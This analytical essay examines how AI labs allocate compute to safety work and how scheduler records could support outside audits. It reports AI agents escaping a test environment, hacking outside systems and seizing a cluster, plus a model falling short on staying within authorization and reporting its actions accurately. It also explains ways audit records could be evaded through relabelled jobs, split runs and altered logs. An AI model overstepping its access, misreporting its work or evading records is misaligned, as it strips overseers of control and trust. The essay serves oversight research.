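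Storage can also be a bottleneck. If one layer produces 8,192 numbers per token, also at two bytes each, recording that layer for a billion tokens takes about 16 terabytes. Researchers can then study the recordings on a few GPUs without loading the model again. But when OpenAI's activation classifiers monitor a live model, they have to check each token as the model produces it, so they need capacity alongside the model for as long as it runs.

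Tighter security can make this access harder to get. Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models to keep hackers from stealing their weights. An interpretability team needs those weights, and a large quota on an ordinary cluster doesn't give it access to them.

Evaluations are often small, as on Shanghai AI Laboratory's Acme cluster, but their timing matters most. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale to gather evidence about their behaviour. When a large run depends on such results, a small test that waits a day in the queue can delay the run by a day. Labs therefore have a practical reason to run these tests first. OpenAI gave safety and alignment jobs priority when it moved work to more secure environments.

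Monitoring increases the compute that evaluations need. An evaluation with tools that needs 1,000 GPU-hours of inference uses about 1,200 when monitored at OpenAI's average overhead. All 1,200 might count as safety work, although the researchers get the same results as they would without monitoring.

### For and against a fixed share

The Superalignment team's history is a good argument for giving safety work a fixed share of compute. Leaders had to approve the team's compute every quarter, and its position weakened when Sutskever lost his influence. According to Kahn's source, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. A quota in the scheduler would have stayed in place until somebody openly changed it.

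A fixed percentage of current compute also has the advantage of growing with the lab. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity was only about 2 per cent of its capacity two years later. If larger models are harder to control and take more compute to study, an amount set years earlier will support less and less of the relevant research.

But a percentage chosen in advance may have little to do with how much a team can use. If an accelerator draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 0.04 gigawatts would run about 28,600 of them, or more than 1,100 for each of the team's 25 members. That is a lot for small experiments, but not for training large models or running automated researchers. The refused requests suggest that the team was far from having too much.

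A fixed share also gives managers a reason to relabel existing work. To reach 20 per cent, a manager can count monitoring, alignment training or routine tests as safety work without starting any new research. A narrow definition of safety work prevents some of this, but it may discourage researchers from building safety into the main training run, where Altman and Brockman's preferred approach would put much of it.

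*The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's approach to safety, argues that safety researchers need access to frontier technology, and that a lab that botches a major pretraining run or can't find enough compute loses most of its chance to contribute. This is a better reason to avoid giving safety work a very large share of a lab's compute than a small one, because giving up 2 per cent would rarely decide whether a pretraining run succeeds. The argument can also justify almost any amount of compute for making models more capable, since a lab can always say that it needs to stay near the frontier before it can make AI safe.

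Amodei argued in September 2026 that investing in risk prevention isn't enough if models improve too quickly for it to keep up. Even a lab that reserves a fifth of its compute for safety may release a new model before its researchers understand the last one. According to Mathur's account of Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic is therefore going to try a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may not use the model for research that improves the capabilities of future models, but they may use it for security, alignment and safety research once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. The policy lets safety research with the model start before capabilities research, but it doesn't guarantee safety researchers any compute.

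A lab could also set targets for results. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a method of attacking its own safeguards that outperforms the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty programme. A target like this is harder to meet by relabelling jobs, but it works only where researchers can define success in advance, which is difficult in basic research.

A guaranteed minimum for alignment and interpretability research seems better than a high percentage for everything that counts as safety. The lab would have to define which work qualifies, specify the minimum in GPU-hours on current chips, and raise it as total compute grows. The scheduler could lend out whatever the researchers don't need. Monitoring should have a separate budget because it needs more compute as the amount of inference it covers grows. If the two shared a budget, monitoring would take compute from research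 whenever the lab ran more agents.

### Compute received and research achieved

Two teams with the same GPU-hours can get very different amounts of research done. One may have older chips, wait longer in the queue or lack access to the newest model. Output also depends on skilled people and, increasingly, on AI agents that write code and run experiments.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its compute, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By that estimate, a team with agents and 70 per cent of its compute would do about as well as one with all its compute and no agents. The question was hypothetical and covered research staff in general, so people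 who train large models for safety experiments might answer differently.

In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent compute a day at customer prices. For a team of 25, that comes to $60,000 a day, enough to rent 1,250 GPUs around the clock at $2 per GPU-hour. The agents probably use far fewer GPUs than that, since customer prices include a margin, but a lab could still change a small team's apparent share of compute considerably by including or excluding its agents.

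Agents may also worsen the chip shortage. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the company cautioned that compute availability may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run. A safety team that can write experiments several times as fast will benefit little if its compute quota stays the same.

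The benefit from agents also depends on the kind of work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching over training runs but only 29 per cent of those that involved building environments for training and evaluating models. Safety evaluations need many such environments. OpenAI's safety and post-training researchers said that people came up with all the key ideas behind their contributions to its latest models, although agents helped carry them out.

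## OpenAI's restrictions of July and August 2026: where the freed chips went

A lab can also protect itself by stopping work it can't yet do safely, which frees accelerators for other jobs. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked outside systems. It later published figures on where some of the GPUs went.

### What OpenAI stopped, and when

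OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company shut down the container service for its training jobs, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In reinforcement learning, models often write and run programs as part of a task, and containers separate those programs from other systems. Without the service, such jobs could not generate rollouts. Pretraining has no rollouts, so the shutdown probably affected it much less.

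OpenAI then restored the service with tighter restrictions. Teams had to rework their jobs to run under them, and compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it tested its defences and extended its monitoring. It reviewed the remaining jobs one by one, and some resumed before others.

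On 7 August, OpenAI imposed a separate restriction on Astra alone. It paused all internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter rules on isolation, network access and protection of the model's weights (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra had played no part in the July hack, but after a few days of tests the company could not rule out that it was "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model is classed as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

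Many Astra jobs were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment jobs to the approved environments first, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that other research and product work continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

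OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

### What the allocation figures imply

In the week after 7 August, the allocation of GPUs to Astra-class models fell by "a further 59.2 percent". The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. The company did not give the number of GPUs, but the three percentages are enough to work out the proportions. If *A* is Astra's allocation before the change and *O* is that of all other models, then

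0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

This makes *O* about 2.9 times *A*, so Astra had roughly a quarter of the GPUs in the jobs that OpenAI analysed. The table shows the change for every 1,000 GPUs in those jobs.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

The total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI rounded the 85 per cent offset, but this makes little difference, because any offset between 80 and 90 per cent would mean a fall of 1.4 to 3.2 per cent.

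### Did the chips move from Astra to other models?

OpenAI thinks researchers moved some training and experiments to models they could still use. It also mentions anecdotal reports that staff found other uses for the blocked compute. This is consistent with a busy cluster, where freed GPUs go to the next job in the queue. But the 85 per cent figure could overstate how much of the rise the Astra restriction caused.

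Other models' GPU use may have been recovering from the July shutdown at the same time. OpenAI doesn't give exact dates for the two-week pause, but if it began on 20 July, it ended around 3 August. Teams that had just finished adapting their jobs to the new container service would have started more jobs the following week, even if OpenAI had never restricted Astra. There is no comparison group, such as a similar lab without the restriction, to show how large this recovery would have been. The next table covers several possibilities, using the same 1,000 GPUs and assuming that Astra's allocation would otherwise have stayed level.

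| Rise in other models' allocation without the Astra restriction | Extra GPUs that the restriction explains | Share of Astra's fall that they offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 128 | 85% |
| 5% | 91 | 60% |
| 10% | 54 | 36% |
| 17.2% | 0 | 0% |

In the bottom row, the other models would have got their extra GPUs from elsewhere in the company, and the restriction would have reduced reinforcement learning by the full 151. This is possible because the figures cover only a selection of reinforcement learning jobs, and GPUs could have moved between those jobs and pretraining, serving or the investigation of the hack. Experts told Fortune in August that the compute for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, Forlini reports. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would be 2 million to 7.5 million GPU-hours, or fewer if the experts used the higher prices that customers pay.

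The starting point was also unusually low. Suppose the analysed jobs had 2,000 GPUs before 20 July and 1,000 by early August. The total of 977 a week later would be almost unchanged from early August but less than half the total before the shutdown.

Astra's jobs were also unusual, because most of its allocation in these experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to tests of the new safety and security measures. If that was still true just before 7 August, fewer than 128 of Astra's 255 GPUs were doing other work. Astra then lost 151 GPUs, so more than 20 of those must have come from safeguard tests, though some of those tests may have finished. The restriction would therefore have taken only part of the 59.2 per cent cut from ordinary work on Astra.

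OpenAI's allocation figures don't show what the substitute jobs were for, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls the company's account of its automated research unusually granular. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company shifted resources towards safety, and Mark Chen later gave a figure of 5 to 10 per cent of computing resources. Some of the 128 extra GPUs may therefore have run alignment experiments on older models, but they could equally have trained a future product. Both uses would count as "other models", and an outsider would need reliably labelled job records to tell them apart.

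### Restricting a model without idling its chips

OpenAI concludes that compute under new controls "remains valuable and flexible". That makes such controls cheaper, which helps anyone who wants labs to accept them. At $2 per GPU-hour, leaving 151 GPUs idle for a week would cost about $51,000, while leaving 23 idle would cost about $8,000. At a lab with hundreds of thousands of GPUs, a saving of that proportion could lead managers to agree to a restriction quickly instead of arguing about it for a month.

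The restriction also cut Astra's allocation by more than half within a week. If the danger is that a model with exceptional hacking skills will escape from a weak test environment, the lab needs to keep that model out of weak environments. Meanwhile, it can use the same chips to train less capable models, provided those models' safeguards are good enough.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* interprets the same numbers less favorably, as a test of how much such a rule can do even at a company that wanted it to succeed. It points out that the compute went to other uses. If the aim is to give safety research time to catch up, moving the chips to another model may achieve little.

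Jakub Pachocki argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that better algorithms tend to come with access to compute. He was writing about AI progress in general, but the argument may also apply to the restrictions. Researchers who lose access to Astra can still use the freed chips to improve a training method on another model, then apply it to Astra once the restriction ends. In the same essay, published on the same day as the allocation figures, Pachocki says he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards.

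### How much did development slow down?

Research may have slowed by more than the 2 per cent fall in allocated GPUs. Before the restriction, researchers could have used the GPUs for other models but chose Astra, presumably because they expected more from it. If a GPU-hour on the substitute jobs was worth 70 per cent as much to them as one on Astra, the 128 extra GPUs replaced the value of only about 90 Astra GPUs. The lab would then have lost the value of 61 GPUs in every 1,000, or about 6 per cent.

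To learn how a very large reinforcement learning run changes its best model, a lab has to do that run, because extra experiments on smaller models can't fully replace it. OpenAI restarted its large run 39 days after it shut down the container service, but the delay to the run itself may have been shorter or longer. The company called the run "planned" in August and wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so it isn't clear whether the run had already begun. The larger runs that OpenAI held back were for future versions of Astra, so they didn't have to finish before the first version came out, six days after the restart.

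GPU figures also don't count staff time. Greg Brockman says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI moved 25 per cent of its production engineers to securing its own systems. He adds that safety, security and alignment are becoming "almost the bottleneck" to development. An engineer who spends August rebuilding test environments can't build anything else in that time, whereas a GPU can switch to another job in minutes. Many Astra jobs stayed paused because someone first had to move them to an approved environment, and extra GPUs could not speed that up.

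Other measures suggest that researchers at OpenAI stayed busy. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company's growing supply of compute and better coding agents probably both contributed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports from an OpenAI chart that the median researcher's daily spending on agents held at around $150 to $165 into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to Astra. If so, they were using Astra more as a research assistant in the same weeks that OpenAI was cutting the GPUs for training it. The GPUs running Astra for researchers would not appear in the allocation figures, which cover only reinforcement learning.

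### Narrow and broad restrictions

The July container shutdown affected every model whose training depended on the service, and reinforcement learning fell sharply. The August rules applied to one class of models, and the total hardly changed. Researchers seem to have close substitutes under a narrow restriction but not under a broad one. The comparison is rough, because the July shutdown was sudden and broke working software, whereas by August teams had adapted to a stricter environment. Some of the GPUs freed in July may also have gone to pretraining or other work that the figures don't cover.

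If this is right, a lab should decide how broad a restriction needs to be based on its purpose. A rule for one model is enough to keep that model out of unsafe environments. To slow development as a whole, the lab would have to limit its total training compute, or at least decide how the freed chips may be used. OpenAI comes close to saying this when it writes that debates about the pace of AI should include how best to use compute that is subject to controls.

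A lab could settle that in advance by having the scheduler add the freed GPUs to the alignment and interpretability teams' quota for as long as a restriction lasts. In the example, that would be up to 151 of every 1,000 GPUs. The teams could use them immediately for experiments on older models. Experiments on the restricted model would still have to wait for approved environments, so OpenAI's decision to move safety jobs into those environments first would matter as much as the extra quota.

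Work can also move from one company to another. Anthropic paused some training that summer too, and Fortune (2026) describes both companies as trying to look careful without slowing down so much that customers leave for a more capable rival. They disagreed on what was necessary, and by mid-August Anthropic's position was that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A lab that slows down alone can't control what its competitors do with their chips. Pachocki told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate this kind of pacing across labs and countries.

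OpenAI next held back a model because of the model's behavior, a decision that had little to do with the supply of chips. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that the company abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The new model was less prone to avoiding tasks, among other improvements, but it fell short of OpenAI's standards for staying within its authorization and for telling users accurately what it had done. OpenAI gave no new release date.

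## Proposals to use scheduler records in outside oversight

OpenAI used its own data to work out how GPUs moved between models in August 2026, and outsiders could not check the result. Researchers, lawmakers and the chief executive of Anthropic have proposed ways to verify claims like this. Few of the proposals mention schedulers, but accounting records usually already exist on Slurm clusters, so they are probably the easiest evidence to provide to an auditor.

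### What a job record contains

The table shows part of a hypothetical Slurm record for one pretraining job.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | 730412 | Which other records belong to the same job |
| User | jlee | Who submitted it |
| Account | pretrain-main | Which team or project the lab charged |
| Nodes | 1,024, listed by name | Which machines it used, and so which chips |
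| Assigned resources | 8,192 GPUs | Its size |
| Start and end | 3 May, 09:12, to 6 May, 09:12 | 72 hours, or 589,824 GPU-hours |
| State and exit code | Failed, 1 | It ended with an error |
| Job name | m7-stage2 | A hint at best |

No field in the record identifies the model, the training data or the purpose of the work. Administrators can set Slurm to keep a copy of the script that started the job, which often gives the location of the settings and data, but those files may have changed since. Kubernetes keeps less. By default it deletes its event log after an hour, so a lab has to export whatever it wants to keep.

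The lab also controls the database. An administrator can alter old records or set Slurm to delete them after a certain time. As a simple protection, the lab could send an auditor a cryptographic hash of each day's records, a short code that changes if anything in the records changes. The hash reveals nothing about the jobs, but if the auditor later asks for the records, they have to match it. This lets the auditor detect later edits, but not labels that were false from the start.

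### Converting GPU-hours to training operations

Legal thresholds for AI models usually count operations, the individual calculations done in training. GPU-hours convert to operations as follows:

operations = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation, as in Denain and Wu's cost formula, is the fraction of peak speed achieved. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, to calculate it. Training took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so that many GPU-hours at peak speed would have produced about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Meta therefore achieved about 35 per cent utilisation. Its technical paper gives 38 to 43 per cent for the main training configurations, so some of the GPU-hours probably went to restarts and other interruptions.

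An auditor who has only job records must guess each job's utilisation and type of arithmetic. The type matters because the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The auditor can still use the records to calculate an upper limit on the computation a job performed. The next table gives the H100-hours needed to reach three thresholds.

| Operations | At Llama's 35% of 16-bit peak speed | At 100% of 8-bit peak speed |
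|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 80,000 | 14,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 8 million | 1.4 million |
| 10²⁶ | 80 million | 14 million |

No real job comes close to the efficiency assumed in the last column, so a run that used fewer GPU-hours than that column lists can't have reached the threshold. If a run's GPU-hours fall between the figures in the two columns, the auditor needs to know more about the job.

At the largest labs, total computing capacity rules out very little. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 equalled 1.74 million H100s, which could provide 80 million H100-hours in 46 hours. The auditor would therefore have to find out which jobs belonged to which model.

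### What counts under EU and Californian law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have extra duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat 10²³ training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers may estimate the total from hardware use, with a formula like the one above, or from the size of the model and its training data. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30 per cent.

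California's SB 53, also from 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The AI Act's explanatory text also lists synthetic data generation, which SB 53 doesn't mention.

The table adds up the training of a hypothetical model on H100s. The speeds are fractions of the 16-bit peak.

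| Work | Million GPU-hours | Speed | Operations | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at the lab's own site | 40 | 35% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Pretraining continued in a rented cluster | 24 | 35% | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 40 | 15% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic training data | 20 | 10% | 0.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Not mentioned |

The total under California's rules is 10.1 × 10²⁵, just over the state's threshold of 10²⁶, and the total under the EU's rules is 10.8 × 10²⁵. No single row reaches 10²⁶. An auditor who saw only the lab's own site, or left out the reinforcement learning, would conclude that SB 53 did not apply.

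Restarts can hide even more compute, because a preempted job keeps its number and Slurm's standard command for printing records shows only the latest attempt unless the user asks for duplicates. If a job on 1,000 GPUs runs for three stretches of 50 hours and a last one of 10, the default report shows 10,000 GPU-hours instead of 160,000. If staff restart the job by hand, each attempt has its own number, and the auditor has to link the attempts by name, account or the checkpoint each one loaded. Separate clusters and cloud accounts have separate databases, so a lab that wants a reliable total should give each model an identifier and use it across all of them.

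Neither law requires a lab to keep scheduler logs or hand them over. The AI Act requires developers to document the computing, training time and energy that went into a model, and the Commission may request further information, which could include logs. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and prohibits materially false statements about how they follow it. Job records might help prove such a statement false.

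The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, and that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July hack. The federal government used emergency powers in January 2024 to collect information privately from leading developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

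### Checking chips instead of job records

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for a government to verify training without trusting the lab's own records:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The lab keeps a record of each training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read the stored fingerprints.
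4. The lab shows which run produced each fingerprint, and trusted computers repeat a small part of the training to confirm it.
5. A register of chip owners makes it harder to train on machines that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a hidden run uses 1 per cent of a lab's chips, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those chips. Inspectors would need 3,000 checks for the same chance of finding a run on 0.1 per cent of the chips.

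The scheme identifies the model, which a job record cannot do, but it depends on changes to the chips and on methods that researchers had not fully worked out. In 2025, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues reviewed similar ideas in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, including chips that could report how much computing a training run had used. According to IFP, some optimistic counts put the number of people working on this kind of technical verification at barely 50 worldwide.

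IFP recommends a public-private consortium to develop four techniques. Meters on a data centre would infer the type of work from signals such as power draw. Chips would securely report their own use. Automatic spot checks would rerun a sample of the work. A trusted AI system could read a lab's confidential records, answer one agreed question and then have its memory wiped. This last technique seems best suited to job records, which are already machine-readable. IFP cautions that the inspected party might trick the AI, and that a robust system would need several methods whose results agree.

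Cloud companies could provide evidence sooner. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they keep records and verify who their large customers are. A provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. But it may see only part of a run. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so somebody would have to combine their records. Google trains its models on its own chips, so the provider's records would come from Google itself.

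IFP also wants labs to publish how they divide compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, other research and serving customers. A lab with well-labelled accounts could produce most of this from its scheduler and serving records. IFP would keep this disclosure voluntary and reserve legal mandates for information about risk management. Voluntary figures are useful, but a lab can stop publishing them when outsiders most want them.

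### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Amodei admits in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). In September, he therefore proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The proposal is modelled on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

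Anthropic began with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction.

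Job records would suit this arrangement well because the GPU-hours in them give an upper limit on training operations without requiring the number of parameters. One standard way to estimate operations starts from that number, which METR may not be allowed to see if Anthropic treats it as part of the architecture.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six would see one slice of the company's output and spend most of its capacity keeping up. This objection is serious for incident reports and risk reviews, which people have to read one by one. It matters less for job records, because a short program can add up a million of them and pick out the few dozen largest jobs for a closer look.

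### The White House accord's auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

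The auditors are supposed to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set a common auditor or testing method, so each auditor may have to negotiate access to job records with the company that pays for the audit.

An auditor could use scheduler records as a complete list of the jobs that should have been monitored. Suppose a lab's rules require monitoring for every reinforcement learning job that uses tools. The scheduler lists 4,000 such jobs in a quarter, but the monitoring system has data on only 3,940. The monitoring data alone would not reveal that the other 60 existed. The auditor should start with those 60, especially if they were large.

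The auditor could also look for chips that were busy when the scheduler had no job on them. This matters because the agents in OpenAI's July incident took direct control of one of the company's clusters, as IFP recounts. Software with that control might run work outside the queue or change the records afterwards. The lab should therefore send copies of the records to a separate system, where the cluster can add new entries but can't change or delete existing ones.

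The accord covers how models behave and how companies guard against harm, so its auditors may never examine how a lab allocates its compute. If they or embedded evaluators did, three claims would be natural to test.

### "No run exceeded the threshold"

For this claim, the auditor adds up the GPU-hours of every job that contributed to each model and compares the totals with the table of thresholds. A lab could get a low total by giving parts of one run different names, by recording reinforcement learning under a product team's account, or by leaving out a rented cluster.

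A chip inventory is the best check on missing records. A lab with 100,000 H100s has 216 million GPU-hours in 90 days. If scheduler records account for 200 million and maintenance and idle time for another 10 million, 6 million remain unexplained. Those hours are enough for 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations at Llama's efficiency, or 4.3 × 10²⁵ at full 8-bit speed. That is too few for a whole run above California's threshold, but the missing hours could push a run over it if the recorded part was already close.

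The inventory also has to be complete. Purchase records and cloud invoices would help, and IFP recommends that the US government keep a register of AI chips based on sales data from chipmakers.

Outsiders can check a lab's total computing only roughly. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing from both its reported power capacity and its cloud spending. For the end of 2025, the estimate from spending was about 6 per cent lower than the one from power, but for the end of 2024 it was about a third higher. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42 per cent of OpenAI's, while its power capacity, according to an estimate in an OpenAI memo, was about 75 per cent of OpenAI's. Data like these could show that a lab was hiding half of its chips, but are too imprecise to reveal a hidden twentieth.

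### "The paused run stayed paused"

Job records can show when a run's last job ended and when the next one began. For instance, they could show whether OpenAI's large reinforcement learning run had started before the company held it back in August. But they would not reveal work that continued under another name.

If a lab secretly continued a large pretraining run during a pause, the run would be hard to disguise as many small jobs, because its accelerators have to exchange results at every step. An auditor could list every job that used more than, say, 1,000 GPUs during the pause and ask to see what each one trained. Reinforcement learning is easier to hide, since rollouts can run on scattered chips and look much like serving a model to users.

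Checkpoints offer a stronger test. When the pause begins, the lab gives the auditor a hash of the latest checkpoint, say from training step 400,000. When the run resumes, its first job should load that file. If it loads one from step 430,000, training continued during the pause. The lab could still train a copy and use what it learns, so the auditor would still need the list of large jobs.

Power data could sometimes show whether a site had switched between pretraining and serving, because pretraining usually draws more power and produces large, coordinated peaks. IFP calls it an open question whether this would work against a company that tried to disguise its jobs. A power meter also can't show that a run has been paused if a different run of similar size replaces it on the same chips. When OpenAI restricted Astra, for example, a meter might have registered almost no change.

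Some pauses are hard to verify because the promise is vague. Mathur reports that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. Labs run many trials before a large run, and scheduler records don't show whether a two-week job on thousands of chips is one of these trials or the start of the run. Anthropic could make its promise clearer by specifying the largest job it will allow before January.

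The proposed 14-day waiting period would be even harder to check with scheduler records, because it exempts safety research. The scheduler might show which team's agents used the model, but an auditor would have to read samples of the agents' work to learn whether it was safety research.

### "The safety team received its share"

Accounting records are the most informative scheduler records for outside oversight, and also the easiest to manipulate. They show how many GPU-hours each account held, on which chips, and how long its jobs waited in the queue. If OpenAI had set up an account for Superalignment and published its definition of the promised 20 per cent, a few lines of code could have tracked progress against the promise every week.

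However, the lab assigns the account labels, so managers can raise the reported share by relabelling existing jobs. Invoices and power data can't expose this, because a GPU draws the same power whether it is training a model to be honest or to sell products. IFP mentions a rule that would allow reinforcement learning only if it aims to improve alignment, and says compliance may be impossible to verify in principle.

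Sampling is the practical way to check a lab's reported safety share. An auditor could draw 100 GPU-hours at random from the safety account, find the job behind each and ask an expert to classify it from its script and results. Drawing GPU-hours instead of jobs weights each job by the compute it used. If the lab reports that 10 per cent of its compute went to safety and 20 of the 100 draws are ordinary product work, the best estimate of the true share is 8 per cent. The margin of error is roughly plus or minus 0.8 points, leaving aside disagreements about borderline jobs.

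Sampling only the account would miss safety work charged to other accounts, so the auditor should sample those too. Job records also leave out requests that leaders refused before the team submitted a job. To find those requests, an auditor would need budget documents, messages and conversations with staff. METR has proposed that labs allow evaluators to interview employees in private. Such interviews are probably the most useful check on a promise like OpenAI's.

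### Trade secrets, cost and staff privacy

Job records could help a competitor because they show how many chips a lab has, when it began its next model and how it divides work among the stages of training. Even job names can reveal a method. Anthropic made a similar argument after METR studied the company's internal data for about eleven weeks and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving around twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might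 show others how to go faster.

IFP considers such concerns manageable. In its view, leading labs in the US and China already understand most general technical facts about training, and the public interest in how companies automate their research outweighs commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs. Both positions are reasonable, but McCandlish's is stronger when applied to the causes of a speed-up than to the three claims above, because an auditor can confirm that no run exceeded 10²⁶ operations without publishing any job records.

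The public then has to trust the auditor. Companies currently choose their own evaluators, which experts have criticised. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. An auditor who isn't allowed to publish the evidence should at least be free to say which records the lab withheld.

Storing job records costs almost nothing, since a million records take up only 2 gigabytes even at 2 kilobytes each. The main cost is staff time for labelling jobs consistently, linking restarts and explaining gaps, though a lab that wants to manage its own budgets needs most of this anyway. Verification hardware costs far more. IFP puts the price of equipment just for testing the methods at hundreds of thousands of dollars for one advanced AI server and more than $3 million for a full rack. It also warns that some verification devices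 may give attackers new ways into a data centre. Copies of job records carry a smaller risk of the same kind, because they effectively map a lab's most valuable machines.

The records also show which employees worked at night, whose jobs failed and who stopped submitting jobs. A lab can replace names with codes before an auditor sees the records, and none of the calculations above would change. But in a team of five, colleagues could often guess which code belonged to whom. The auditor may also need to speak to the owner of an unusual job, and asking the lab for the name would tell managers which job had attracted attention. Embedded evaluators could avoid this by holding the list that matches codes to names themselves.
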